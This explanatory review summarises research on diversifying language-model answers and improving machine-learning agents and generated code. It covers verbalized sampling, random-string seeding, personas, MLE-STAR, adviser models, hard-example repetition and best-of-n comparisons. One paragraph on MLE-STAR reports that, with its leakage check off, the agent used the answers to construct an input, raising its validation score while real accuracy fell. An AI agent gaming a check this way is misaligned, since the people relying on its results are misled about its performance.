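Zhang and colleagues also used the method to produce training material. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 competition maths questions with each prompt. Another model solved them, and three small models trained on all the solved questions, so nobody had to pick out the best ones. The small models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests before this training. Training on questions from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions requested as a plain list raised it to 34.3%. The best variant of verbalized sampling, which asks for further batches in the same conversation, raised it to 37.5%.

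Generating five answers takes more time and tokens than generating one. The basic version also lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

For a task with one best answer, the probabilities are a poor guide because they reflect how typical each recommendation is, not how well it would work. If a model asked how to forecast sales lists boosted trees at 0.6, last week's figure at 0.3 and a hierarchical model at 0.1, a random draw would still produce the hierarchical model only 10% of the time. The list becomes useful when the user fits all three methods and compares them. Asking only for improbable answers adds another risk, because it rules out boosted trees even for the shops they suit.

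### A choice calculated from a random string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. To choose among three forecasting methods, a model might write "k7R", add the characters' standard numerical codes (107 + 55 + 82 = 244) and divide by three. The remainder is 1, so it takes the second method, because the methods are numbered from zero. Models devised such procedures themselves. When the options were supposed to be chosen with unequal probabilities, they often switched to a more elaborate calculation that weights each position in the string differently.

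A longer string helps because the biases of single characters largely cancel out. If the characters are independent and the number of options M is prime, the total variation distance between the resulting choice and an even split is at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) · Π 2d_i

where d_i is the same distance for the remainder of character i alone. With three options, ten characters and a substantial bias of d = 0.25 in each, the limit is 0.0007. The characters in a model's string aren't really independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for correlated characters and a different calculation.

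In one test, five models had to imitate a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. With a plain request, GPT-4o always answered tails. With the string, its error fell from 0.117 to 0.010, where zero is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as low as a random number generator's.

The method also made answers to open-ended requests more varied. Out of eight answers to the same question, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 4.70 distinct ones when told to be diverse, 5.57 at a higher temperature and 6.19 with the string. According to *String Seed of Thought*, a summary from Sakana AI, where Misaki and Akiba work, the method outperformed the alternatives in all six categories of question. But in the paper's results, it tied with the higher temperature on naming and with paraphrased prompts on product recommendations.

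The method makes answers longer and requires some arithmetic, which models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get wrong. Some models use only the first character of the string, which brings the bias back. Misaki and Akiba warn that the method isn't effective for tasks with a single correct answer. An even draw among three methods would raise the hierarchical model's share from 10% to 33% for the new shops, but it would lower the share of good recommendations from 60% to 33% for shops where boosted trees are best.

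### Personas, constraints and bolder ideas

Product development usually has a selection step, because a company can survey customers before it builds anything. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's and students' ideas for new products that would sell to college students for under $50. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10% by purchase intent, but they were much more similar to one another than the students' ideas were.

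The researchers tried several ways of making GPT-4o's ideas more varied:

- **Personas and constraints.** They ran 20 sessions, each with a different invented customer, such as a nursing student on night shifts, or a different requirement, such as that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope. Both raised diversity significantly.
- **Sonnets.** Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to each session had a much smaller effect, so the added material apparently has to bear on the product.
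- **Drafting first.** The model wrote short drafts and revised them to be more different before finishing. This helped modestly.
- **One idea per session.** Diversity fell sharply. A model that can't see its earlier ideas probably keeps returning to its default.
- **A "bold ideas" agent.** It took 100 ideas and made each one bolder, twice over. Against the researchers' expectations, this reduced diversity.
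- **Human problems.** Another agent took the problem behind each student's idea and proposed a different solution. This was particularly successful, but it needs people to find the problems.

The failure of separate sessions casts doubt on the five-draft calculation. Five fresh requests may produce the least varied set of five drafts, and a single request for five different methods could produce a more varied one. The bold agent's failure suggests that models also have a default interpretation of "bolder", and that a model can push different ideas in the same direction.

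Pooling ideas from four companies' models made them more varied without any special prompt. On a scale where 1 means completely unrelated ideas, the mixed pool scored 0.763, compared with 0.773 for the students and 0.682 to 0.756 for the four models separately. The difference between the pool and the students was not statistically significant. Pooling requires access to several models, but it avoids having to find out which one is the most varied. The choice of model can matter, since o3-mini, which produced an unusually large number of desk organisers, scored only 0.495.

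More variety didn't necessarily mean better ideas. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the lower its purchase intent tended to be. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median in both novelty and purchase intent. A company that widens its search should therefore expect to discard more of the ideas it finds.

### Searching the web before drafting

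Prompts can only draw out what a model already knows. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, noticed that models proposed logistic regression even for a contest on classifying toxic comments, and suspected that they were favouring familiar patterns. Their agent looks for something better before it writes any code:

1. It searches the web for four effective models for the task, with example code for each.
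2. It writes a program for each one, scores it on validation data, and merges the programs for as long as the score improves.
3. It switches off parts of the merged program to find which part affects the score most, then tries several changes to that part alone. It repeats this with other parts.
4. It combines two complete solutions made in this way.

Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of its attempts at 22 Kaggle contests. AIDE, the scaffold in which o3 kept drafting boosted trees and convolutional networks, won medals in 25.8% when it also used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each figure has a standard error of five or six percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's headline figure of 63.6% comes from running MLE-STAR with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing it with AIDE's 25.8% combines the effects of the scaffold and the model.

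The search changed which models the agent used. AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a design from 2015, for image contests, while MLE-STAR mostly used newer ones such as EfficientNet and vision transformers. But the two agents also differ in how they refine and check their programs, so web search doesn't explain all of the 18-point gain. Combining solutions accounted for 6 of those points. EfficientNet was also one of o3's defaults in AIDE, which suggests that searching for the current best model can replace one common choice with another.

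MLE-STAR selects programs by validation score, which can be misleading. In one contest, Nam and colleagues turned off the step that checks for data leakage, the use of information that wouldn't be available in practice. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but accuracy on the real test fell from 80.3% to 73.4%, because the agent had used the answers to construct one of the program's inputs. When the validation score is misleading, each further attempt is another chance to pick a program that scores higher without being better.

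Agents have improved much since then. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports medals in 70.2% of attempts on the full set of 75 contests, with each attempt limited to 24 hours. Its agent saves a working copy of the whole project whenever it gets a result. It periodically decides whether to continue from the current copy or an earlier one, and whether to change its approach. Trying an unusual method is less risky for an agent that can return to an earlier copy.

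### A second model that supplies ideas

An agent that stops at its first working program might do better with an adviser. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes the code and can ask a second model for help when progress stalls. The second model reads the work so far and recommends one next step.

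The researchers trained a small adviser, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 situations from ten Kaggle tasks. An idea earned 1 if the program's score improved after the coding model carried it out, 0 if it didn't improve or the program failed, and −1 if the advice was in the wrong format. They then tested it on 51 other tasks and scaled the scores so that the worst human entry got 0 and the best got 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code.

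| Adviser | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5 | 60.9 |

The trained adviser equalled a much stronger model on average and beat it on the best of three runs. Training made the adviser recommend changes to the input data more often and changes to the model type slightly less often. The improvement therefore didn't come from overcoming a preference for simple or common models.

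A control experiment on 22 easier tasks suggests that early stopping was a large part of the coding model's problem. The model scored 69.7 alone and 80.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice. When the adviser always replied "Keep improving the performance of your solution", it scored 75.0. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call this effect small, but it is about half of the total gain. Asking for help made no difference by itself, since the model scored 68.7 when the reply offered no suggestions.

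With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, a run cost $1.40 on average, compared with $0.90 without an adviser. Training the small adviser was far more expensive because judging each idea meant running a complete machine-learning program, which the researchers did in parallel on 128 graphics processors.

### Repeating the hard examples

Other researchers have tried to weaken simplicity bias in the learning sense, by changing what a network sees in training. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, start from a simplified transformer that learns one feature of the data at a time. Early on, the weight v that it gives a feature grows at a rate proportional to

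λ²v²

where λ is the strength of the feature. A feature half as strong therefore starts out growing a quarter as fast. A training method called sharpness-aware minimisation spreads learning more evenly across features, but a version for language models needs about twice the memory and six times as long as ordinary training.

Their substitute, which needs less computation, is to repeat the hard examples. They train a tiny model briefly, record how its error on each example changes, and use those records to sort the examples into two groups. They then use the higher-error group more often in the main training. About 38% of the problems in a collection of 262,000 maths problems counted as hard. The two-part code also implies that this repetition should help.

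Four models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters all did better on maths tests, by up to 18% relative to ordinary training. The extra training steps weren't responsible, because repeating the same number of random examples gave no improvement and repeating easy ones made the model worse. Duplicating and rephrasing hard problems together worked best. Rephrasing alone helped less than duplicating alone, perhaps because only about half of the rephrased versions still counted as hard.

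The experiment measured whether models answered maths problems correctly, which is very different from measuring how well they advise on methods. A model could learn harder mathematics and still recommend boosted trees for every problem. The same approach could be applied to advice by repeating cases where the usual method fails, but someone would first have to establish which method is right in each case.

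### Training towards a chosen spread of answers

If the aim is for a model's answers to vary as much as people's do, developers can train it on people's answers. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two independent answers match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. They then divide the model's figure by the target population's:

R = Σ q(a)² / Σ p(a)²

Here q(a) is the model's probability of giving answer a, and p(a) is the share of people who give it. If R is above 1, the model is too narrow, and if R is below 1, it is too varied. If a model splits its recommendations 70/20/10 among the three forecasting methods and human forecasters split theirs 50/30/20, R is 0.54 / 0.38, or 1.42.

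In one trial, researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models were too narrow at the start, with typical ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth was about right, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it too narrow, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey. After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the target on every survey. A developer who fine-tunes on only a few hundred examples could therefore make a model worse.

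On programming problems, before fine-tuning, both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike in structure than accepted human solutions, while both Qwen models' programs were less alike. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches the human level, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may not have been useful, because the models' programs were counted if they could be parsed as Python, whereas the human programs had all passed their tests. Still, prompting the Qwen models for more variety would have moved them further from the human level.

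A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a model chooses well, or even as people do. If people preferred boosted trees half the time and the model preferred last week's figure half the time, with the other shares matching, R would still be 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model which predicts human answers closely must have a ratio near 1, but a ratio near 1 doesn't imply that a model predicts human answers closely. Where most people use an unsuitable method, a perfectly trained model will recommend it as often as people use it.

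### Better code, or just more attempts

Many published techniques are meant to make generated code faster, cleaner or safer. They often call the model several times, so part of their advantage over a single attempt may come from the extra calls. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of such techniques and retested many of them with the same number of calls.

The baseline was best-of-n sampling. The model writes n programs, a ranking procedure scores them, mostly by how many suspicious patterns a code analyser finds, and the user keeps the top one. This adds a selection step to the five-draft procedure. Kadam compared 66 prominent techniques with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 had better average results on their own target than a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. If none of the 66 differed from best-of-n,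 one or two would still have had such a win by chance.

A test of fewer techniques on four models, with 4, 8 or 16 calls each, had a similar result. Best-of-n matched or beat each of five alternatives (planning, self-revision, a reviewing agent, retrieved examples and instructions to write good code) in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that it didn't use to rank outputs. With one call, asking for quality or for a plan increased the number of maintainability problems on every model.

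Sending the analyser's warnings back to the model beat best-of-n only on the number of warnings. A model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for all four models. On one old, well-known benchmark of programming problems, the technique reduced the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points. That loss didn't appear on problems from contests held after the models' training, so it may be due more to the models having probably seen the old benchmark than to the technique.

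Best-of-n has the same weakness when its selector is poor. On two Gemma models, drawing more programs lowered the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests. The ranking evidently placed some tidy programs that didn't work above working ones, and a larger pool contained more of them. A team that has good tests should run those first and use the analyser only to choose among the programs that pass.

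In about half of the cases Kadam examined, techniques for producing faster code shortened the measured running time without reducing the number of instructions the processor carried out. Better use of memory can have this effect, but running time also varies with whatever else the computer is doing. These gains probably didn't come from better algorithms, which would normally reduce the instruction count too. Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves either. Across 13 current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code.
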